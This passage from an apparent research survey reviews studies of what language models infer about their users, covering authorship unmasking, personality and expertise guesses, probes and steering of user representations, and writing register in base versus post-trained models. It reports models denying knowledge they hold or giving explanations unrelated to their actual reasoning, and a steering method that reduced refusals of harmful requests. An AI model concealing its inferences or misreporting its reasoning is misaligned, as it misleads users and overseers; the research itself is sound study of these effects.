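The teenager was writing for a teacher, so the formality may have reflected the audience rather than the writer's age. When Lee added a sentence asking the models to consider that writers adapt to their audience, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%, though the three weakest models did not improve detectably. Telling the models, truthfully, that the answers came from a community-college biology final lowered Fable 5's accuracy from 94% to 69%. The study shows that some recent models mistake the way a person writes on one occasion for a sign of who the person is. It used only three texts and had no human comparison, so it can't show how common such errors are.

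### Naming the author

Models can sometimes identify the specific writer. *Language Models Model Us* mentions an early case in which GPT-4's base model identified the essayist Gwern with 92% confidence from a 300-word comment. This is a single anecdote, but since this was a base model, the ability must have come from pretraining.

By April 2026, journalists were finding that a public AI assistant could also identify them from their writing. Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished political column. It also identified her from a school progress report, a fantasy novel and her college application essay from 15 years earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle as saying that Opus 4.7 needed between 124 and 1,441 words to identify her,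 depending on the text.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). They gave models one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML, a machine-learning conference. A blind guess would almost never be right. Fable 5.2's confidence was also informative, since on recent public texts, 87% of the answers it gave with at least 25% confidence were right.

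Success depended heavily on how much of the author's writing the model had probably seen. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but 2% of comments by users with none. Desai and colleagues had the model rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer's name. It identified the reviewer behind 76% of the reviews by people it rated most familiar and none of the reviews by people it rated unfamiliar.

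This is strong evidence that models learn particular people's writing from text, but we can infer much less from it about strangers. A six-year-old has no public writing for a model to recognize, so a model can only compare the child with other people. Piper saw something similar when she tried texts by friends who publish little. Claude didn't name the friends, but it named other people in their social circle, apparently because people who talk to each other pick up the same habits.

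### Personality

Psychologists usually describe personality by five traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness, and measure them with questionnaires. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 Facebook updates of each of 1,000 people. The models' ratings of these traits correlated with the people's questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The ratings therefore account for only about 8% of the variation in those scores.

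The result is weak, but friends did no better. For 68 of the users, ratings by Facebook friends correlated with the users' own scores at 0.30. On conscientiousness, the models' ratings agreed more with the friends' ratings than either did with the users' own scores. The models may have picked up the cues that people use to judge one another, including the misleading ones.

Everyday requests in a short conversation seem to reveal little about a person's personality, but a chatbot can infer more by asking questions meant to reveal it. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 people exchange 15 messages with GPT-4, which then rated their personalities from the transcript. The average correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot was told to find out about their personality, and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant.

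### Expertise on a particular question

Someone who asks why the sky is blue may need an explanation in terms of Rayleigh scattering or just bouncing light, depending mostly on how much physics they already know. Age and education are only rough guides to this, because a history professor may know no more optics than a teenager.

Systems that estimate expertise from wording rely on fairly crude cues. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), for example, assumes that novices use less jargon and fewer words per sentence, and combines these measures with a language model's judgment. A physicist who types "why is the sky blue" would count as a novice by these standards, because the question is short and contains no jargon.

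Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, tested whether GPT-4o judges an asker's expertise consistently. They gave it each question five times and had it place the asker on a five-level scale from novice to expert, or answer "Unknown". They scored agreement between runs on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. With a plain prompt, agreement was 41 on one set of questions and 31 on another, where 83% of the answers were "Unknown". Some other prompting methods produced higher agreement, but often only because GPT-4o nearly always answered "Unknown" or because the method took a majority vote over several attempts.

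The questions came from exams and had no real asker, so this experiment measures stability rather than accuracy, and "Unknown" was arguably the right answer. Cao and Huang also point out that anyone can look like an expert by pasting a jargon-heavy question from the web. They propose that the assistant ask the user questions, and in their experiments, a system that asked an average of 1.2 questions was nearly three times as accurate at estimating expertise.

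In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), forty students put 1,270 questions to a chatbot and rated their own expertise on each one from 1 to 5. Four earlier text-based methods missed these ratings by 1.16 to 1.35 points on average. Always guessing "novice" would have done better, missing by 0.95 points on average, because the students rated themselves novices on 651 of the questions.

GPT-4.1 did much better when it first saw ten of the same student's questions with their ratings, with an average error of 0.49 from text alone. Some of the gain presumably came from learning how that student tended to rate themselves, but the wording also helped, since the error was 0.79 when the ten examples had typing patterns instead of text. An assistant answering a stranger's first question has no such examples. Of the properties in these tests, expertise on the question at hand is probably the most useful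 for a good explanation and among the hardest to infer from a single message.

### Topic clues and memorized text

A skeptic could say that none of this involves much understanding of writers. The model may have memorized the text along with its author's name, or it may predict that a writer is a man because the text is about hockey.

Models can name a writer without having memorized the particular text. ICML never published the reviews that Desai and colleagues used or the reviewers' names, so no model could have learned from the web who wrote which review. For their public material, they collected texts that appeared after the release of Claude Opus 5.5, and the model still named an author of 43% of recent language-research papers that a detector did not class as AI-written. Naming an author still depends on memory of that author's other work.

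Topic is harder to remove. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords for each of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, it did so 53% of the time, and with the full text and a request to name the author, 76% of the time. Knowing who works on a subject is not enough to explain these results, but a full paper also contains much more subject matter than five keywords, so the gap is not all due to style. Reviewers also reveal who they are by citing their own papers. Fable 5.2 named the author of 80% of public reviews that did this and 17% of those that did not.

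Desai and colleagues separated style from content more directly by having Gemini 4 Argon paraphrase texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning. On 398 private reviews, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon fell from about 41% to about 15%. On stories, Argon's accuracy fell only from 19% to 16%. Wording therefore seems to matter a great deal for identifying who wrote a review, while a story's content can reveal its author almost as often as the original text does.

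Researchers can hold the topic fixed when studying properties such as age or religion. The student essays and Lee's exam answers each respond to a set question. *Splits! A Flexible Dataset for Evaluating a Model's Demographic Social Inference* (Caplan, Chakraborty and Goldwasser, 2025) uses 3.6 million Reddit posts by six groups, including teachers, construction workers and Catholics, on 200 neutral topics such as cooking and photography. Content still differs within a topic. For example, teachers might photograph people while construction workers photograph skylines. The group labels are also indirect, because they are based on which forums a person has posted in.

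A model shouldn't necessarily ignore topic, because what people write about is evidence of who they are, and an ideal predictor would use it. Relying on topic becomes a problem when different people ask the same thing. The child and the physics student both ask about the sky, so the topic doesn't help a model tell them apart, and it has to rely on wording, spelling and the rest of the conversation.

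### Inference on request and inference unasked

Nearly all of these studies explicitly prompt the model to guess facts about the writer. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a prompt adapted from Staab and colleagues that describes the model as an expert investigator, proposes a guessing game and requests step-by-step reasoning. An ordinary question, such as one about the sky, includes no such instructions. A model that can guess a writer's age on request might never estimate it while answering an ordinary question, or might estimate it without using it in the answer.

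Piper concludes that Claude knows exactly who it is talking to within a few substantive exchanges. Her tests don't show this, because she asked for a name each time. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of what models infer about people from their questions, warns that inferred demographics can influence the tone, length and content of replies. That is plausible, but testing it requires comparing ordinary replies to different people or probing the model's internals for the inference.

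Models also sometimes reveal less than they can infer. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026), a minor blogger, found that Claude Opus 4.7 claimed not to know of him but reliably named him from his writing. In a follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, the next version, Opus 4.8, refused to guess far more often, and its guesses were never correct. Commenters disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model to hold back or its ability had declined. One commenter found that Opus 4.8 recognized his writing in one test but not in another, even after several rounds of persuasion. A refusal or a claim not to know is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

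Models' explanations of how they identified someone deserve similar caution. Piper found that the reasons Claude gave for naming her were often nonsense, even though the name was right. In Lee's study, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations after learning the correct answers, more than any other model, though its guesses had been the least accurate. Desai and colleagues found that about 96% of the checkable claims in several models' explanations were true, but a true fact about a writer may have played no part in the guess.

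## How a model represents the person it is talking to

Researchers search a language model's activations for its user model, the representation it forms of the person it is talking to. They do this because asking the model about its user doesn't show what it assumes while answering an ordinary question. The question itself may prompt the model to estimate what the user is like.

### How to look for a user model

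To look for a representation of the user's age in a model, researchers start with conversations from users whose ages are on record. They train a probe to predict age from the model's activations, usually those at the last token before the reply. They then alter the activations while the model answers a new question and check whether the answer changes to suit a user of a different age.

The usual alteration is to add a direction v that points from "adult" to "child", multiplied by a number N that sets the strength:

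h′ = h + N·v

Researchers call this steering. Like deleting a direction, it tests use, whereas the probe tests only presence.

The model computes its activations from the conversation, so they cannot contain more information about the user than the conversation does. If a child has typed "I'm six", almost any record of the words will reveal the child's age, including the activations of a model that doesn't use it.

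### The dashboard study

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, applied these steps to LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta. They found no suitable set of real conversations with labeled users, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate about 13,900. In a typical prompt, they requested a conversation between an assistant and a male user, with an instruction to make sure the conversation reflected his gender. As a check, they had GPT-4 classify the simulated users' attributes. Its classifications matched the labels for 88% of users on age, 93% on gender and 95% on social class, but it usually couldn't classify education unless the user mentioned it.

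The researchers trained two sets of probes. One set read the model's activations after the added words "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on), which push the model to consider that attribute. The other set read the activations at the end of the user's last message, with nothing added, so it gives better evidence of what the model infers without being prompted to.

The steering test used 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered toward opposite groups. GPT-4 then judged which answer belonged to which group, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

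Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later trained a classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of short sequences of words and letters, without a language model. The table compares its accuracy with the probes' accuracy. The steering results are for the probes with nothing added, which steered better.

| Attribute | Probe, words added | Probe, nothing added | Word and letter counts | Steering success |
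|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Social class | 97% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

The probes do no better than counting words, but the steering results are more impressive. Without steering, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights to a user who asked about getting to Hawaii. When steered to represent the user as having a low social class, it answered that there were no direct flights.

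Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displayed the probes' estimates during a chat, and 19 people used it while asking for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A program that labeled everyone a college-educated adult woman would have scored at least 82%, because all 19 had college degrees, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

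Chen and colleagues repeatedly saw probes misclassify users in ways that matched the model's behavior. For example, one man complained that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed that the probe had classified him as female. A probe's accuracy about real people is therefore a poor measure of how well it detects the model's representation of them.

### Why synthetic conversations flatter a probe

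A model asked to write a conversation that reflects a user's gender will fill it with words that hint at that gender. Real people mostly don't give such clues about themselves. For example, a physicist who wants help with a party outfit has no reason to mention wavelengths.

Garg also trained the word-count classifier on the conversations GPT-3.5 wrote and tested it on those LLaMa2Chat wrote. Accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for social class, so part of what the classifier had learned was how GPT-3.5 writes such users. Chen and colleagues had found that their probes generally did better in later layers, and took this as a sign that the probes were picking up more than the raw text. That argument looks weak, because a classifier using only the raw text did as well as the probe on the best layer. Garg correctly concludes that the probe scores neither establish nor rule out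 a user model.

Viégas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, illustrated the problem in a talk with the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", from which the probe for social class predicts a wealthy user. The probe may be detecting something about the user, which she called a world model, or only something about the word "Rolls-Royce", which she called a word model.

Messages that also describe other people can help show whether a probe detects the user's traits or just reacts to certain words. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on 2,500 artificial messages in which users stated their own gender, race and class and also described someone different, such as a poor user with a rich neighbor. A probe that reacted to the word "rich" would fail on these messages. For the three largest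 of the four models, the probes ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other more than 98% of the time. The models evidently represent whom a description applies to, at least when the user states it outright.

Probes trained on such statements may still miss what a model infers from ordinary conversation. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested this on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes on 15,000 prompts that began with a cue to the user's attributes. On similar prompts, the probes' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best, was 0.98 or 0.99. They then tested the same probes on conversations without planted cues, using as the right answer whatever the model itself chose in multiple-choice questions about the user. The score fell to between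 0.39 and 0.43. Probes trained on those conversations reached about 0.7. (About half of the texts without planted cues were adversarial prompts rather than everyday chats, so even this test was somewhat artificial.)

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) provides modest evidence that real conversations leave some trace of the user in a model's activations. Linear probes for users' demographic groups beat both random guessing and always choosing the most common group, but only in some of the later layers.

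### Stereotypes as clues

The dashboard study's training data contained stereotypes, because the models that wrote the conversations used them to signal who the user was. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) separated stereotypes from stated identity. They built 14,000 conversations from templates for three chat models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Some simulated users first stated their demographic group. All of them asked for advice on six topics, which were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of some group, such as miso soup or beer.

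The probes were trained only on users' introductions, with a "no information" option for users who had stated nothing. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

When the user asked directly, for example "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Less direct requests sometimes revealed the assumption. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A model's answer to a direct question about the user is therefore a poor guide to the assumptions behind its other answers.

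Stating one's identity helped, but did not always override stereotypes. When users gave their gender and then discussed topics stereotypical of another, the probe for Llama misclassified their gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often.

Steering the models toward the stated identity largely fixed this. For users who had stated no identity, steering toward "no information" did not fix it, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Over neutral conversations, the probes for Llama and Gemma also drifted toward classifying the user as a child. The models may have begun to treat these users as children, or the probes, which were trained only on introductions, may have misclassified later turns.

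Bouchaud and Ramaciotti applied their probes to messages in which users mentioned only a name, a job or a taste. In the three larger models, the gender the probe read from a job tracked the share of women in that job in US labor statistics, with rank correlations from 0.79 to 0.87. The class it read from a job tracked hourly wages less closely, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.70. These representations fit the workforce fairly well overall, but they will get the gender of most male nurses wrong.

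Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, connected the internal change to the change in answers. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether they contained implicit cues to the user's identity, such as playground games for a child. Both versions ended with a request for five movies. The researchers measured how far the cues moved the activations:

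s = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

Cues that the user was a child changed the recommendations in all five models tested, while cues that the user was White changed them in none. The more a conversation's child cues moved the activations, the more the recommendations differed, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.71 across the models. The correlation reached 0.87 for another group. In the three smaller models, deleting the activation direction associated with a cue often suppressed its effect. This worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping. But deleting one cue's direction often disturbed the effects of other cues.

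This is good evidence that the models use the signal. It is less clear whether the signal represents a *person*, because a parent who talks about playground games might also get recommendations for children's movies. The direction could represent "this conversation is about childhood" and have the same effect on the list.

All of these experiments need access to activations, so they use open models that are small by current standards. With closed models, researchers can study only behavior. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests to choose between two jobs "as a man" or "as a woman". But when its memory included a note that the user played a sport associated with men, it chose the stereotypically male job 83% of the time. It chose that job less often when the sport was associated with women. GPT-5 may have inferred the user's gender or linked the sport directly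 to the job.

Newer models also respond to who the user is when they recognize the name. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told 24 models that the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Compared with their answers to ordinary users, 22 of the models stated lower confidence that they would act as they had just said they would. Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence fell by 5 percentage points. The latest GPT and Claude models almost never mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning.

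### Revealed beliefs

A probe can correctly identify what a model assumes about a user even when the assumption is false, so researchers need to check the probe against something other than the facts about the user. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research lab Transluce, proposed using the model's "revealed belief", meaning what it assumes about the user, inferred from its answers to follow-up questions. The follow-up doesn't mention the user attribute being tested, but a good answer depends on it. If a user asks where to renew a driver's license and the model gives an address in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. For the question "why is the ski bloo", a suitable follow-up might be "What should I read next?" Recommending picture books rather than an optics textbook would suggest that the model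 assumed the user was a young child.

Another language model judges which value of the attribute each reply assumes. The researchers average its probabilities over several replies:

p(a) = average over replies of P(judge chooses a | reply)

The revealed belief is the value a with the highest average. The paper then sets two main tests for any method that claims to extract a user model. The reading test requires the extracted value to match the revealed belief. The control test requires that if the activations are changed until the method extracts a different value, the revealed belief changes to that value too.

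One method uses a decoder, a second copy of the language model fine-tuned to answer questions about the first copy's activations. The decoder receives the activations where it would normally receive text, followed by a question such as "What does the model believe is the user's age group?" Unlike a probe, a decoder can take questions about attributes that were not in its training data.

To train it, the researchers generated instructions that each revealed one of 80 user attributes, and questions whose answers depended on that attribute. In one example, the instruction said that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asked how many calories to eat. The researchers kept only examples in which the model's reply reflected the attribute, and did so more strongly than a reply without the instruction. This left 78,964 examples for Llama 3.1 8B and 109,514 for the 70B version.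 They left six attributes, including gender and age group, out of the main training set to use as tests.

The decoder received activations only from the user's question, not from the instruction. The question "How many calories should I be eating per day?" contains no information about how often the person exercises, so the model must have carried that information forward from the instruction. This partly answers Garg's objection.

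A decoder given activations from one middle layer read the model's beliefs about the user roughly as accurately as one given activations from every layer. To try to control the model's replies, the researchers adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder's answer changed, for example from "female" to "male". This usually changed the replies when they used the all-layer decoder, but barely changed them when they used the middle-layer decoder. A method can therefore read a belief accurately without finding the parts of the network that use it to produce replies.

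The team also found 14 neurons that influenced whether the model placed a user in France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Turning these neurons up changed the country the model named, and the decoder's answers tracked the change reasonably closely, though it had not been trained on such changes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced similar paths from a user's love of lifting weights to the word "Male" in a made-up Wikipedia entry. That experiment forced the model to state a gender, so it shows more about how a model reaches such a conclusion than about how often it does so unprompted.

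Holmov and colleagues trained vectors specifically to control a model's answers about its user. One copy of the model read a conversation, and another saw only a question about the user. The researchers trained a vector of 128 numbers to carry the information the second copy needed to give the first copy's answer. Steering with these vectors changed 78% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about its user to the target answer, compared with 21% for steering on the ordinary activations and 13% for a random direction. The edits were not very precise, since they also changed 37% of answers about other attributes. Steering the model's estimate of the user's intent from hostile to benign also reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%.

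Choi and colleagues also used PRISM, a collection of real conversations between chatbots and people who had filled in a survey about themselves. To find the model's revealed belief about a user's gender, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to write a Wikipedia-style summary box about the user and, separately, the user's obituary. They kept the conversations in which both replies assumed the same gender, whether or not it was correct. The decoder matched the user's real gender 61% of the time, while the model's answers when asked directly matched it 56% of the time. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time.

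The decoder thus predicts the model's beliefs about the user better than it predicts the user's actual traits, as it should. It also predicted the model's revealed beliefs better than a linear probe trained on users' real genders, even though the probe had trained on PRISM conversations and the decoder had not. Most studies train probes on true labels, which finds what someone could infer about the user, and this may differ from how the model represents the user.

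The gap between 73% and 61% is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it seems. If both figures cover the same conversations, the decoder must have been right about the model and wrong about the user in at least 12% of them, so the model's belief was wrong at least that often. With only two genders, the belief could have been right in anywhere from 34% to 88% of conversations. If the decoder's errors about the model were unrelated to the model's errors about users, the belief would have been right in about 74%. Comparing revealed beliefs directly with the survey answers would measure faithfulness much better than comparing each with the decoder.

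A follow-up question meant to reveal a model's belief about the user can create that belief. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 models for a story about the user, the main character was nearly always female. Yet when Holmov and colleagues averaged Llama 3.1 8B's user vectors over many conversations and decoded the result, the default user was a middle-income European man. Some of what looks like a belief about the user must therefore come from the story or question format. Choi and colleagues found only heavily biased follow-ups for the 70B model and for attributes other than gender, so their evidence about revealed beliefs in real conversations covers one attribute in one small model.

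For the 70B model, the answers could be checked only against the users' real genders. The decoder was right 47% of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. Asking the model directly got the right answer 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. The low scores for direct questions suggest that the model mostly declined to name either gender.

### Pretraining or post-training?

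Both pretraining and later training could lead a model to represent its user. Pretraining rewards a model for working out who is writing and for whom. Choi and colleagues point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give replies that people rate highly. People prefer replies that suit them, so this training also rewards a model for working out who is asking.

The best evidence that models learn these associations in pretraining comes from OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled 10 billion tokens of that text and had GPT-5 label the gender of people described as doing various jobs and sports. Across these jobs and sports, the share of women in the text correlated at about 0.8 with the gender that a probe read from OLMo's activations when a user mentioned the same job or sport. Training on web text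 is also the most obvious reason that models from France and China reproduced American stereotypes.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that this is only a correlation. It also compares two different things, since the text describes nurses and boxers in general, while the probe measures how the model represents the user. The model may learn to associate nursing with women during pretraining, then learn to apply such associations to the user during post-training.

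Holmov and colleagues found that the three models they tested, each from a different developer, represent users in similar ways. They rotated one model's user vectors to line up with another's, then inserted the rotated vectors into the second model. In cases where the two models had disagreed about a user, this gave the second model the first one's belief 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation. Overlapping web text would explain the similarity, but so might similar post-training.

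A direct test would run the same conversations through a base model and the assistant made from it. If a probe trained on the base model beat a word-count classifier, and its direction also steered the assistant's replies, then pretraining would have built the representation of the user and post-training would have kept it. If the base model held the information but steering had little effect on its continuations, post-training would have taught the model to use that information. If a probe worked only in the assistant, post-training would have created the representation. Researchers could also apply the base model's probe to blog posts and letters to test whether the model represents the user like any other author or as a special role.

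None of the activation studies described here compares base models with post-trained ones, but other papers do so on related tasks. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gave models a demographic profile and compared their ratings with those of real people in that group. The profile improved the match for 10 of 11 base models. Among 12 post-trained models, it helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), base models matched the spread of people's real opinions more closely than their post-trained versions did in every comparison, partly because the post-trained models' answers were so repetitive. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained models to write the user's side of a conversation, and starting from a base model generally produced more humanlike users than starting from an assistant.

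These results make it unlikely that the ability to use information about people first appears in post-training. But they concern models that speak *as* a person. A model that can write convincingly as a six-year-old might still use Rayleigh scattering to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue.

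## Whether models write in the registers people use

If models learn from web text who is speaking and to whom, their writing should change with the situation, as people's does. Post-trained assistants write dense, noun-heavy prose in almost any situation, but base models write much more like people. The sameness of assistants' prose is therefore poor evidence about what models learn from web text.

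### Measuring register

Biber's method for comparing registers, multidimensional analysis, starts with counting. In 1988 he counted 67 features of vocabulary and grammar in texts from 23 registers. The features include contractions, nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "radiation") and present participial clauses, which attach an "-ing" verb to a sentence. Here are two invented sentences that give the same fact in 14 words each:

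- For a journal: "Atmospheric molecules preferentially scatter short-wavelength radiation, producing the blue coloration of the daytime sky."
- For a child: "The sky's blue because air bounces blue light around, and that's what you see."

| Feature | Journal | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Nominalizations | 2 | 0 |
| Present participial clauses | 1 | 0 |
| Adjectives before a noun | 3 | 1 |
| Contractions | 0 | 2 |
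| "You" | 0 | 1 |
| Average word length in letters | 7.6 | 4.4 |

A single count is weak evidence, since a journal article may quote someone who says "that's". Biber therefore used factor analysis, which finds groups of features that rise and fall together across many texts. Texts with many past-tense verbs also tend to have many third-person pronouns, for example, because stories are mostly about what other people did. Each group of features defines a dimension, and a text's score on it is a weighted sum:

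score = Σⱼ wⱼ (xⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

Here xⱼ is the text's rate of feature j, and mⱼ and sⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that rate in a reference collection. The weight wⱼ is negative for features typical of the opposite end of the dimension. If texts in the collection average 14 contractions per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 19, then a children's science book with 52 is two standard deviations above the mean, and contractions add 2wⱼ to its score.

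*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) lists the two ends of each of Biber's six dimensions. The last column gives a kind of text near the first end.

| First end | Other end | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Involved | Informational | Phone call |
| Narrative | Non-narrative | Romance novel |
| Situation-dependent reference | Explicit reference | Live sports commentary |
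| Overt persuasion | Neutral exposition | Business letter |
| Abstract | Non-abstract | Academic article |
| Elaborated while speaking | Integrated | Speech |

Contractions, "you" and "because" move the child's sentence toward the involved end of the first dimension, while long words and adjectives before nouns move the journal sentence toward the informational end. Nominalizations count toward explicit reference. Real scores need much longer texts than these. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) uses texts of at least 400 tokens.

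### Continuing a human text

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, fiction, blogs and transcripts of speech. They asked each model for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, then compared the results with what the human author wrote next. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 in two sizes.

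GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, nominalizations at 2.1 times, and "that" clauses as subjects ("That the sky is blue is well known") at 2.6 times. Its vocabulary was also unusual, with "tapestry" appearing in 23% of its texts. The post-trained Llama models also used denser grammar than people did, while the base models used most features at close to human rates. The larger models were no more humanlike than the smaller ones.

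A classifier that adds up weighted feature counts distinguished the base models' text from human text about 75% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the post-trained models. A classifier that also used combinations of features did better on the base models.

Milička and colleagues ran a similar test on 16 models with British texts. They compared each model's shift in style with the normal difference between two halves of the same human text. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B shifted only about as much as human authors do between halves. Most models moved toward informational production and explicit reference, and explicit reference was the hardest dimension to get right. This fits Reinhart and colleagues' results, because GPT-4o overused nominalizations, which count toward explicit reference.

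The shift also depends on the kind of text. When Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's chat mode with a mode that continues text, fiction changed most on the first two dimensions, while press and academic writing changed little. This could be because the chat mode's usual register is already close to journalism and academic prose.

Results in Czech were much worse. The best model's Czech text was about as far from human style as the worst models' English text. English makes up most of the training text for these models, so how well a model writes in human registers probably depends on how much text in that language it was trained on.

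### The shift from post-training

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared more pairs of base and post-trained models. The researchers took 100 openings of 75 to 100 tokens from each of five kinds of human text. They had both models in a pair continue the same openings and kept each continuation within 20% of the length of the human one.

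Their first measure was overlap with a corpus of about 600 billion tokens of mostly human text from before 2023:

overlap density = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ

N is the number of words in the continuation, and ℓᵢ is the length of the longest run of words starting at word i that also appears in the corpus.

| Kind of text | Human | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
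| Fiction | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| News | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |

The human figures are inflated because the corpus includes some of the collections the human texts came from. Comparing base and post-trained models is more useful, though a base model can also raise its score by reproducing web boilerplate.

The second measure was the share of texts that AI detectors flagged, which was much higher for post-trained models than for base models. Pangram, the most accurate detector, flagged 9.2% of base-model texts and 98.5% of post-trained ones. GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. These figures probably make base models look more human than they are. Companies that sell detectors have good reason to focus on text from assistants, since those are the models most people use, and when Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers on base-model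 text, the classifiers could recognize that text.

The two kinds of model also received different prompts. Base models were given raw text, while post-trained models were given a chat request, such as one to write a news article with a given opening. When Anand and colleagues gave both models in three pairs the same raw text, the post-trained model's detection rate was still higher than the base model's, by 51 points for Llama, 31 for Qwen and 90 for Gemma. Post-training therefore causes a large shift, but the different prompts caused part of the original gap.

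It is less clear which stage of post-training is responsible for the style. Deleting one direction from the activations cut Pangram's detection rate by more than 70 points in seven of 11 post-trained models, while preserving much of their fluency. In the Tulu models, built from Llama 3.1, the deletion was effective after the first stage, when a model learns to imitate example replies, but did little after later stages, except on news. The OLMo models did not follow this pattern. The experiment also measures how easily the style can be removed at each stage, which may differ from how strong it is.

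### Choosing a register from the situation

Nieth and colleagues described a situation to the model without providing a sample of the writing. This is a harder test than providing one, because a model given 500 words of a conversation can copy the contractions without inferring that two friends are talking. For fiction, they told the model that it was a participant in an online forum for short stories and gave it another member's story idea. The other registers were everyday conversation, introductions to research papers, wikiHow instructions and BBC news.

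The researchers converted each text into its 67 feature counts and compared groups of 600 texts using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are human texts, y and y′ are a model's texts, and k is a similarity score that falls from 1 toward 0 as two texts' features diverge. If the human and model texts have the same mix of features, the three terms nearly cancel. Comparing whole distributions of features also detects a model that matches the human averages by writing the same average text every time.

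Two groups of human texts differed by at most about 0.0025. Texts from all seven models, which were open and post-trained, differed from human texts by more than that in every register. Conversation was especially hard, and every model's conversations were less involved than real ones. In the other four registers, the models' texts generally varied less than people's did.

Model size again didn't determine the ranking. Two Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion parameters came closest to human texts in conversation, fiction and news, ahead of models with 70 billion. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little. It helped much more with fiction and news from the smallest Llama model, which had started far from the human texts.

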